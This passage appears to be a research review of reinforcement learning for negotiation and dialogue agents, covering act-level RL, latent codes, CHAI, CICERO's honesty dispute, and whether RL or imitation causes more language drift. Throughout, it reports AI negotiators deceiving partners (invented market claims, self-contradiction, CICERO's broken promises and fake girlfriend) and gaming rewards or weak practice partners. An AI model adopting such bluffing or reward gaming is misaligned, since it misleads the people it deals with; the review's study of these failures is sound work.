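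The company instructs the model not to invent information and tells it that it knows only the target price and the current price. But neither the published rules for the judge nor the programs' checks penalise invented facts. Some of the replies that Zhuang and colleagues praise as better than the human examples appear to break the instruction. In one, the model tells the manager of a hotel for video-game players that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices". Nothing in the published conversation or instructions supports this, although the company edited the prompts for confidentiality and may have removed relevant data.

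The model may have learned the tactic from its human examples. In one training pair, the preferred reply claims that nearby hotels are lowering their prices, and the rejected reply only names a new price. A reward model trained on such pairs will score the claim higher whether or not it is true. A detector that checks only for contradictions with the briefing would miss such claims.

Three experts gave REPO's replies in 30 real conversations an average score of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for GRPO and 3.43 for the untrained model. Of 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes, REPO fixed 75.56% without introducing a new problem, compared with 44.44% for GRPO and 31.11% for supervised imitation. The study did not test the three signals separately, so it does not show how much the judge or the programs contributed. It also does not report the prices that hotels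 accepted or the number of unsupported claims before and after training.

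## Optimising the decisions and leaving the wording to an imitation model

Under a penalty for false statements, the reward still acts on every word the model writes. Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups tried to keep the reward away from the words. In their systems, RL trains only the decision about what to offer or intend, and a model trained on human dialogue puts that decision into words. If c is the conversation so far, z the decision and x the message, then

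p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | z, c) × p(z | c)

RL changes the model's decisions and leaves the wording to a model trained by imitation. The networks in these systems are obsolete, but the experiments show fairly clearly which kinds of changes in language this separation prevents.

### Dialogue acts chosen by RL

In He and colleagues' modular system, described earlier, the manager chose a coarse act such as counter(245) from fewer than ten kinds, with prices rounded into bins, and the generator retrieved a human-written sentence to match. RL updated only the manager, over 5,000 practice dialogues with a frozen partner. For comparison, the researchers used the same reward to train an end-to-end model that chose every word.

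The reward was 1 for a deal at the negotiator's own target price, 0 for a deal halfway between the two sides' targets and −1 for no deal. Paid workers then bargained with each system over Craigslist items and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human its behaviour was.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
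| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Imitation, acts with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| RL, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| RL, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

The end-to-end model's language degenerated, with three sentences making up 81.6% of its messages. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" before offering its target price. People had written the act-based system's sentences, so its grammar could not degenerate in this way.

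The act-based system still became a worse negotiator after RL. The utilities in the table appear to cover only completed deals, since a system that scored −1 in most of its negotiations could hardly average 1.00. When failed talks are counted as −1, as in training, the system's average fell from about −0.11 to −0.56, although RL was meant to raise it. The version with hand-written rules averaged about −0.08.

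He et al. attribute the model's repeated demands to its practice partner, which usually gave in after a few of them, whereas people got annoyed. Restricting RL to choosing dialogue acts prevented the broken language but did not stop the model from learning tactics that work on a weak partner.

### Hidden codes

Dialogue acts have to be designed by hand for each task. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had a network learn its own for Deal or No Deal. Each message received one of 50 codes, and training had three stages:

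1. One network assigns each human message the code that best predicts the next message and the likely deal. The code does not have to predict the message's own words, so "i want the hat" can share a code with a longer sentence that makes the same demand.
2. A second network learns to write a message from a code and the conversation so far. It never sees the point values.
3. A third network, which does see them, learns to predict the code a person would choose. RL later updates only this network.

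In 1,415 conversations, people rated their partners' language from 1 to 5. The table compares the coded system with a word-by-word model like that of Lewis and colleagues. Rollouts are the simulated continuations that the 2017 negotiators used to pick a message.

| Version | Score, codes | Language, codes | Score, words | Language, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.42 | 3.68 | 5.30 | 3.56 |
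| RL | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 | 6.99 | 3.43 |

Human partners scored 6.64 and had a language rating of 3.85. The coded system's language was rated higher than the word-by-word model's in every row, but it already had that lead before RL. RL lowered its rating by 0.08 and the other model's by 0.04, so these ratings do not show that restricting RL to the codes protected the language. Repetition rates are better evidence that it did. The same message appeared at least twice in 12% of dialogues when RL updated the whole model, even with supervised updates mixed in, and in 1% when RL updated only the choice of code.

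In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) used a much larger set of codes. Each message had ten variables with twenty possible values each, or about ten trillion combinations. A negotiation may contain hundreds of words but only a few turns, so choosing a code for each turn also leaves far fewer decisions to credit for the reward than choosing each word. The word-level model in their comparison received one supervised update for every four RL updates.

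| Model | Perplexity | Points | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Words, RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Codes, imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Codes, RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The word-level model scored its points using only five different messages across all the test scenarios. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball several times, which made the simulated partner yield. The coded model scored nearly as well while asking about preferences and varying its offers. Zhao and colleagues tested both models only against that simulated partner, and no people rated the language.

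Since the network that wrote the coded model's messages did not change during RL, the rise in perplexity from 5.35 to 6.14 must come from the choice of codes. Some of that rise may come from a harmless change of tactics. But a frozen network can also produce poor text when it receives a combination of codes that was rare in its imitation training.

Something similar may have happened on MultiWoz, a collection of dialogues about travel and bookings. The coded model's success rate rose from 57% to 79%, while its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human wording, fell from 19.1 to 12.8. The word-level model reached the same success rate with a BLEU score of 1.4 by repeatedly listing train numbers and days, which satisfied the scoring program.

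### Choosing among drafted sentences

In a second approach, the imitation model also helps choose what to say. In *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a GPT-2 model trained on CraigslistBargain drafts five replies for the seller, with blanks for the prices. The system combines these with five possible prices to make 25 candidates. A second network, the value function Q, estimates how much reward each candidate will eventually bring, and the system samples one with probability proportional to exp(Q). Always taking the top candidate made the replies less varied.

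The value function learns from recorded human negotiations, so it needs no simulated buyer. For a reply a in situation s, followed by situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. The maximum covers only replies that the language model drafts for s′. If it covered every possible string, it would select strings that were absent from the network's training data and whose values the network greatly overestimated. The seller's reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the listing price, or −20 if the talks ended in a rejection.

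Sixteen volunteers each bargained twice with three sellers and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Seller | Fluency | Coherence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 4.31 | 3.91 | 3.47 |
| GPT-2, imitation only | 4.06 | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| RL over acts, from He and colleagues | 3.56 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

The first two sellers used GPT-2 models trained in the same way, which would explain their similar fluency. The gain in coherence came from choosing better replies and prices. The volunteers did not rate an end-to-end RL seller. In simulation, the end-to-end RL seller from Lewis and colleagues closed 78% of its sales and CHAI closed 82%. Their average revenues, counting failed sales as zero, were 0.28 and 0.65 of the listing price.

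Verma and colleagues write that, without extra terms in the reward, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful". In one of their sample chats, CHAI, selling a wireless access point, says it has a small scratch on the front. When the buyer later mentions the scratch to argue for a lower price, CHAI replies, "It is not scratched", so at least one of its two statements is false.

Some false claims were already in the drafts. When a buyer asked about a flat whose advertisement said that the tenant pays for utilities, the imitation-only seller told the buyer that the rent included them. CHAI answered correctly for the same flat. A chooser can therefore remove false claims as well as add them, depending on which replies it scores highest.

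### How selection alone changes language

Suppose an imitation model bluffs in 5% of its drafts, and a value function always prefers a bluff when one is available. If a bluff has probability p and the system drafts n replies, the chance that it sends a bluff is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five drafts, this is about 23%. With ten, the number Lewis and colleagues used for rollouts, it is 40%. In a six-message negotiation, the chance of at least one bluff rises from 26% without selection to 79% with five drafts per message. The language model is unchanged, and it would sometimes have written each of these sentences without selection.

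The same formula explains why selection protects grammar so well. If a garbled sentence has a one-in-a-billion chance of being drafted, its chance of being chosen from five drafts is at most about five in a billion, however highly the value function scores it. Bluffs are common enough in human bargaining to turn up among a handful of drafts, but selecting from five drafts still can't make a bluff more than five times as likely. A policy over hidden codes has no such limit. If one code usually produces bluffs, RL can raise that code's probability to nearly one.

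Yarats and Lewis's results include a case of this. Their negotiators sometimes changed an agreement while appearing to restate it, as when one side says "you get 2 hats" and the other replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". This happened only with rollouts, which do not update the model, so the false restatements came from selection. People also rated both systems' language 0.13 points lower with rollouts than without, a larger drop than RL caused.

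### Wording tied to planned moves

The most ambitious version of the split was CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private pairs, then all reveal their moves at once, and no promise is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described the system in 2022. It produces a message in four steps:

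1. A planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations, and picks CICERO's own move.
2. The planner passes the writer an intent, which consists of that move and a move for the other player. From the moves that the other player might plausibly make, it picks the one that is best for CICERO.
3. The writer, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, drafts a message that fits the intent.
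4. Filters discard drafts that make no sense, contradict the intent or would lower CICERO's expected score.

The planner learned by reinforcement learning through self-play without messages, with a penalty for departing too far from human play. The model that wrote the messages learned only by imitation, from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games.

The dialogue model needed an intent label for every human message to learn how intents relate to words. Because players often lie, labelling each message with the moves that followed would have taught the model to promise peace when the intent was an attack. The designers therefore trained a separate model on conversations that a lie detector had classified as truthful, and used it to label each message with the moves the message implied, so a false promise of peace got a peaceful label. In a small test, 97% of the labels matched their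 messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Diplomacy experts judged messages from three versions of the writer in 126 situations, before any filtering.

| What the writer saw | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

CICERO then played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the points, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The study did not test a version whose dialogue model was trained by RL, so the ratings show that supplying an intent helps, but not whether it works better than optimising the wording.

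### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled the dialogue so that CICERO would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their case rests on the second step, in which CICERO talks about the move it really plans to make. They say this maximises its honesty, though it risks revealing an attack to the victim.

The design leaves several gaps. The planner supplies intents only for the current turn, and intents for later turns come from a model of human play. The planner also recalculates its move whenever a message arrives, so CICERO can make a sincere promise and abandon it an hour later.

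Keeping a promise also has little weight in the final decision. CICERO picks the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where u is the expected value of the move and τ is the probability that a human player would make it after the same conversation. Suppose that breaking a promise is a hundred times less likely under τ than keeping it. The cost of breaking it is then 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. If u is a share of the final score, CICERO will break the promise for any gain above 1.4 percentage points.

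The filters also favour messages for their effect on the listener. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that one filter picks messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". The filter was designed to withhold information so that CICERO would not give away its attacks.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) concluded from transcripts of CICERO's games that it was "an expert liar". In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because the plan with Germany came first, a change of mind cannot explain the promise. The promise was about what France would do if someone invaded, so the gap in CICERO's planning of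 later turns may explain it, though nobody has tested this.

In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent specifies only moves, so it did not constrain this claim. A model that imitates human players will naturally write as if it had a human life. The designers did not tell players in the league during a game that one of them was a machine, but they informed them afterwards.

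These examples refute any claim that CICERO never deceived, including one designer's statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that it would "never intentionally backstab". They do not show how often it deceived.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this in 24 new games between CICERO and people who knew a bot was playing. A program extracted the moves each player promised and counted a commitment as broken if the player didn't make the promised move. CICERO broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages to them, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to CICERO.

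This comparison makes CICERO look better because it sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did. The program found 1.3 broken commitments per player per game for CICERO and 1.4 for people. Only 51% of the cases it flagged were real.

People nevertheless suspected lies in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and 7.1% of those from other people. This is weak evidence that CICERO lied more, because the players were poor at detecting lies, catching only 5 of the 45 that people admitted telling each other.

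Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. The designers ask whether a message matches the current plan, while Wongkamjan and colleagues' program checks whether it matches the final move.

| Behaviour | Designers' rule | Park and colleagues | Program |
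|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere promise that CICERO later breaks | Honest when sent | Betrayal | Broken commitment |
| Silence about a planned attack | Allowed | Deceptive if it is part of a pattern that misleads | Not counted |
| The girlfriend | Not covered | Lie | Not counted |

CICERO was probably more honest under its designers' rule than a model that wrote messages only by imitating human players would have been, though the designers did not measure this. It clearly deceived people under the broader definition. Separating the decisions from the wording restricted lies about its next move but not other kinds of lies.

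Honesty may also have hurt CICERO's results little, because CICERO won mainly through its moves. In 180 games between copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the most useful kind of message gained a player only 0.2 territories more than random messages did, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 territories. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games with people, yet people followed its suggestions to change their plans only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

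CICERO's planner can also help the other side in a negotiation. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from CICERO to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

Tying words to moves would protect honesty less in price bargaining. Suppose a seller plans to ask for $30 this turn but would accept $20. The sentence "$30 is the lowest I can go" fits that plan but is false. Ruling it out would require including the $20 limit in the intent, and the model that writes the message may then reveal it.

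### Separate offers in recent agents

Diplomacy researchers have also tried removing free text. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that use a fixed protocol to agree on joint moves through binding contracts. These agents can't make a false claim in words, but they can't explain an offer or ask an open question either.

The 2026 large-model negotiators of Bergemann and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues revive part of the older designs by keeping formal offers separate from messages, so software can read an offer without interpreting a sentence. Unlike the older designs, they do not freeze the model that writes the messages. RL still trains the wording, so a favourable deal reinforces any bluff that came with the offer.

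A developer could leave the message out of the RL update, so that only the tokens of the offer receive credit. The wording could still shift, because the same parameters produce both the message and the offer. To prevent that, a second, frozen model would have to write the messages. Even then, RL could train the first model to make more of the offers that lead the frozen model to write convincing bluffs.

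## Whether imitation or reinforcement learning keeps language more natural

Leaving the wording to a frozen imitation model makes sense only if models write more naturally after imitation than after RL. Experiments on the small networks of 2017 to 2020 mostly supported this, but since 2025, studies of pretrained models have found that RL often disturbs a model less than imitation does.

### The case for imitation

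The usual argument for imitation is that a model should write more like a person if it learns from dialogues that people wrote. Supervised training scores the model on every word of those dialogues, whereas a reward for the deal does not depend on the wording.

Often, however, people no longer write the examples. Bergemann and colleagues used bargaining dialogues written by DeepSeek-R1, which they warn has its own vocabulary preferences and strategic tendencies. A model that copied those dialogues perfectly would sound like DeepSeek-R1.

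Where people did write the examples, their natural language includes falsehoods. In FruitStand, the imitation seller's claims were false even more often than people's.

Training a model to imitate every word also does not guarantee lively replies. The 2017 imitation negotiator mostly repeated messages from its training data word for word when it talked to a copy of itself. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) saw the same repetition in a model that asks people for charitable donations. Such models tended to repeat the most common sentences in their training data, usually verbatim.

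Supervised training has another weakness, known as exposure bias. The model learns by continuing conversations that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, where one odd message can lead to a situation that no training example covers. RL trains the model on its own conversations, so it covers such situations.

### The case for reinforcement learning

RL may keep a model close to its original language because it trains the model on its own practice dialogues. A sentence the model almost never writes will almost never appear in those dialogues, so training has little opportunity to make it common. Supervised training can raise the probability of any sentence in its examples, including one the model would almost never write.

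Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, of the ways to do a new task, RL tends to find the one closest to the original model in KL divergence. Suppose a buyer gets a reward of 1 for offering $35 and 0 for offering more. The table compares the ideal result of RL with a model that has learned to copy a very formal writer.

| Reply | Original model | After RL | After imitation |
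|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you do $35?" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Would you take $35?" | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0 |
| "I hereby offer $35." | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Any higher offer | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained buyers always earn the reward. Their divergence from the original model is 0.92, or log(1/0.4), after RL and 4.6, or log(1/0.01), after imitation.

No buyer that always earns the reward can be closer to the original than the one in the RL column. Let S be the set of rewarded replies, p the original model and q any policy that uses only replies in S. Then

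KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) + log( 1 / p(S) )

The last term is the same for every q. The other term is zero only if q keeps the original proportions within S.

Real training is less certain to end up there. The convergence proof treats each update as a nearly complete refit to the rewarded samples. Its conditions also conflict if read strictly, because every policy must give every reply some probability, but at least one policy must never give a wrong reply. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks do not generally form the kind of family of policies their proof requires.

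An ordinary gradient step also favours common phrasings. If training adjusts a separate score for each reply, a step of size 1 raises the score of "Could you do $35?" by 0.18 but "Would you take $35?" by only 0.054. This may help explain why Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers came to open so many messages with the same three words.

Like the KL penalty, this tendency protects wording better than honesty. It applies only among replies that earn the same reward, and a successful bluff earns more than an honest reply.

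### How much each method forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their principle by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For supervised training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematical solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six benchmarks of skills unrelated to the new task, such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Among models that did equally well on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them. The models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed closer to the original model's after RL, with a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.56 after supervised training.

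Across these language models, the divergence from the original model on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in a small image-labelling task, where a network had to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit and a picture of an odd digit with any odd digit. Supervised training on arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused more forgetting than RL. But supervised training caused less forgetting than RL when the researchers used labels calculated to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. Nobody knows how to write such examples for a negotiation, but the result suggests that the choice of training examples can affect forgetting more than the choice of algorithm.

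In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. A 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the supervised examples, and they used GRPO for RL. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the trained model's replies beat GPT-4's in a test of general chat. Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of these comparisons and the Qwen model 36.5%.

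| Model and task | Gain, imitation | Gain, RL | Loss, imitation | Loss, RL | Chat, imitation | Chat, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 19.9% | 36.0% |
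| Qwen, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% | 34.6% |

The chat scores are the closest either study comes to measuring natural conversation, and RL barely changed them. Supervised training on arithmetic puzzles made the models almost useless for chat. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more training.

The result may seem surprising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the two methods as minimising opposite directions of KL divergence. Supervised training samples from the target and pushes the model to cover all of it. RL samples from the model and can succeed by concentrating on one part of the target, so it might be expected to abandon old skills faster than supervised training.

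Chen and colleagues tested this expectation in a simulation where bell curves represent skills. When the model was a single curve that had to move from the old skill to the new one, RL did forget slightly more than supervised training. Its overlap with the old skill fell by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for supervised training. When the model had a second curve, RL moved the second curve to the new skill and left the old one almost intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the overlap. A large pretrained model probably resembles the second case. RL also began to forget when the new skill was further from the old one.

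Both studies attribute RL's advantage to training on fresh samples from the model being trained. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of REINFORCE that gave correct answers a weight of one and wrong answers zero. This is filtered imitation with new samples at every step, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Chen and colleagues found little or no forgetting from supervised training when the model generated a new set of correct answers for each pass through the data. This evidence suggests that filtered imitation should cause about as little forgetting as RL if it keeps collecting fresh dialogues, as the GPT-3.5 self-play experiments did.

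When Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama only on the original model's correct answers to the knowledge questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. This is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. According to the formula above, those answers have exactly the right proportions, so copying them should barely change the model, but its divergence from the original was 39.3, far beyond the ideal. The model may have overfitted, since it was trained on at most five answers to each question.

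A larger divergence also did not always mean more forgetting. The same small Llama had a larger divergence, 48.4, when it copied the 70-billion-parameter model, but lost only 28.9 points. Across all the small models in this comparison, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

### A proof that reinforcement learning permits more drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about private reasoning. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer is right. For a model π that reads a prompt x and writes some reasoning and an answer, they define drift as

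drift(π) = average over x of KL( H(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

H is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs need only that it exists. They rest on these assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and prompts, reasoning and answers have a maximum length.
- People, the source of the examples and the starting model all give every possible text some probability.
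- A supervised run is any sequence of models whose cross-entropy with the source of the examples never rises, which means that the models never get worse at predicting it.
- An RL run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, and the reward depends only on the final answer.
- For each prompt, some answers are more likely to be correct than others.

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift is bounded in supervised runs but can grow without limit in RL runs. For RL, they take the reasoning that people are least likely to write and follow it with the best answer. Mixing more and more of this text into the original model never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of all other text towards zero, so the drift grows without limit. In a supervised run, the same change would eventually make the examples too improbable, which the definition of a supervised run forbids.

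The RL result describes what the reward permits, which real training may never produce. The model can learn only from text it samples, and a gradient update does not search for the reasoning that people are least likely to write. The definition of an RL run also omits the KL penalty.

The limit for supervised training may be too large to matter in practice. One of its factors is the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the source of the examples. If people are a billion times more likely than DeepSeek-R1 to write some sentence, that factor is at least a billion. Overfitting to a finite set of examples can also break the assumption that the cross-entropy never rises.

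Like perplexity, this measure of drift counts changes in tactics as well as changes in language. Suppose again that people say "deal" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A model that says "deal" one time in a thousand and otherwise says "no" has a drift of about 5.0, even though every reply is ordinary English. The drift grows without limit as "deal" becomes rarer.

A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The best policy always gives the answer most likely to be right and never the other answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite no matter how clearly it writes.

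Sullivan and Koller reply that this still counts as language drift. They argue that if a model writes human-like reasoning and then the right answer on a problem that people usually get wrong, the reasoning must mean something different from what a person would mean by it. But a model could use words with their ordinary meanings to write correct reasoning that people had not thought of. So the theorem does not prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance.

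### Drift when the task is new

In the accompanying experiment, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five supervised (imitation) runs and five RL runs for each. They measured legibility by having three other models read part of the reasoning, without the problem, and guess which answer it was leading to. A negative number in the last column means these readers followed the reasoning less well after RL than after imitation.

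| Model | Correct before training | After imitation | After RL | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 |

Comparing models with matched accuracy gave similar results. Llama and Gemma models from different RL runs also had more trouble following one another than models from different supervised runs did, which suggests that each RL run drifted in its own direction.

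Qwen could already solve most of the problems but often failed to stop after answering. About two thirds of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RL causes drift when the task is new to the model.

The drift was mild. After RL, the Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" in a problem about a $100 visit to a dog groomer with a 30% discount, then reached the right answer, $70. A person can follow this, although "the dog" means the grooming.

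The test compares RL with imitation but does not measure how legible the reasoning was before training. Part of the gap may therefore come from supervised models becoming easier to read by copying clear worked solutions. The score also depends on how early the answer becomes apparent, so reasoning in plain English can score badly if the decisive sum comes at the end. With only three models, of which Qwen was also by far the strongest, novelty is hard to separate from ability.

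How new the task is to the model could still reconcile much of the evidence. By the formula for RL's Razor, the smallest possible divergence from the original model is log(1/p), where p is that model's chance of success. This minimum is 0.69 if the model already succeeds half the time, 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million. RL may well change the model as little as possible, but on a new task even the smallest sufficient change is large. This agrees with the simulation in which models trained by RL began to forget when the new skill was far from what they could already do.

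The two camps also examined different text. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on unrelated tasks, while Sullivan and Koller looked at reasoning about the trained task. A model can change a lot on the trained task and very little on unrelated ones. After RL on arithmetic puzzles, the 1-billion-parameter Llama diverged by 70.6 on the puzzles but lost nothing on unrelated tasks. When it was trained on each of the other two tasks instead, it diverged by 2.6 and 4.1 on those tasks. For a negotiator, the trained task is the conversation itself, so good scores on unrelated tests do not show that its bargaining still sounds natural.

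Price bargaining is probably not very new to a large pretrained model. The untrained seller in Liu and colleagues' April study already bluffed about its minimum price, and RL mainly had to make such tactics more common. This familiarity would help explain why their trained buyer's published messages are still ordinary English. But language can become unnatural even when a model learns no new skill. He and colleagues' end-to-end model repeated a few ordinary sentences because its practice partner gave in to them. Nobody has tested the novelty explanation on dialogue.

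### Imitation and reinforcement learning in one negotiation study

Bergemann and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods in bargaining between large models. They trained Qwen3 models first to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and then by RL against GPT-4.1. After each stage, they tested the models on 800 scenarios against GPT-4.1 and 800 against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. In half of the scenarios, no price suited both sides. The last two rows of the table show how often the smaller seller model went below its own limit in those scenarios.

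| Measure | Opponent | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's sales below its limit | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
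| 8B seller's sales below its limit | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

Imitation raised the surplus share by 15 to 40 percentage points for both model sizes, in both roles and against both opponents, and made buyers more consistent across cheap and expensive goods. RL reversed these gains. Against o3-mini, imitation raised the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share for the cheapest fifth of its scenarios from 1.8% to 31.5%. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the buyer had learned to scale its offers to an item's value instead of memorising prices.

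Imitation usually lowered the deal rate, but the 8-billion-parameter buyer had been such a poor negotiator that copying DeepSeek-R1 improved both its prices and its deal rate. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the reversal. It was

reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the surplus share is zero if there is no deal or if the deal breaks the model's limit. Suppose a seller with a $20 limit makes no format or consistency errors. It earns a reward of 1.5 whether it walks away or sells at a loss for $15. If it sells for $21 to a buyer who would have paid $30, it earns 1.6. Selling never earns a lower reward than walking away, so the seller has no incentive to check a price against its limit before accepting.

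Liu and colleagues' reward does distinguish a sensible refusal, which earns zero, from an offer that breaks the model's own limit, which earns −1. Their buyer and seller both almost stopped making such offers, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to show that the penalty was the cause.

The reward of zero for walking away explains why RL raised the seller's deal rate, but it cannot fully explain why the buyer's share of the surplus fell. After imitation, the 8-billion-parameter buyer reached a deal in 69.8% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and captured 40.8% of the surplus per deal, or about 28% per negotiation. After RL it captured 20.4% per deal, so its average per negotiation could not have exceeded about 20% even if every negotiation had ended in a deal. RL therefore lowered the buyer's average share per negotiation, which the surplus term in the reward was supposed to raise.

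One possible cause is that conversations that became too long for the training system earned a total reward of zero, while an orderly walk-away earned 1.5. About 3.2% of conversations ran over at the start of training, and the rate fell as the model learned to finish sooner, which is easy to do by conceding. Bergemann and colleagues argue that these cases had a negligible effect on training, but they did not test whether the rule affected prices.

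The study measured outcomes but not language. It reports no human ratings of the messages and no count of false claims. The researchers used a KL penalty to preserve language quality but did not check whether it worked. They also did not train a version by RL alone. Copying a stronger model's bargaining led to better prices than RL with this particular reward, but the results do not show which method kept the messages more natural.

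### Repetition in a persuasion model

Shi and colleagues did ask people about their model's language, though the model was a version of GPT-2, which is now obsolete. It drafted several replies at each turn of a conversation about donating to the charity Save the Children. A filter discarded drafts that repeated an earlier sentence or contradicted what the two sides had said. A selector then chose a persuasive reply from the rest. The selector was trained on one expert's choices in ten conversations, which took about three hours to collect.

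The full system also used RL to train the model that wrote the drafts. The reward was highest for the reply a person had given, lower for a draft with a recognised persuasion strategy, and lowest for repetition or contradiction. Fifty people talked with each version and rated it from 1 to 5. A higher repetition score means less repetition.

| Version | Repetition | Consistency | Fluency | Persuasiveness | Average donation |
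|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 3.17 | 3.95 | 4.17 | 2.33 | $0.33 |
| Filter and selector | 3.78 | 3.98 | 4.37 | 2.72 | $0.62 |
| Filter, selector and RL | 3.50 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 2.98 | $0.53 |

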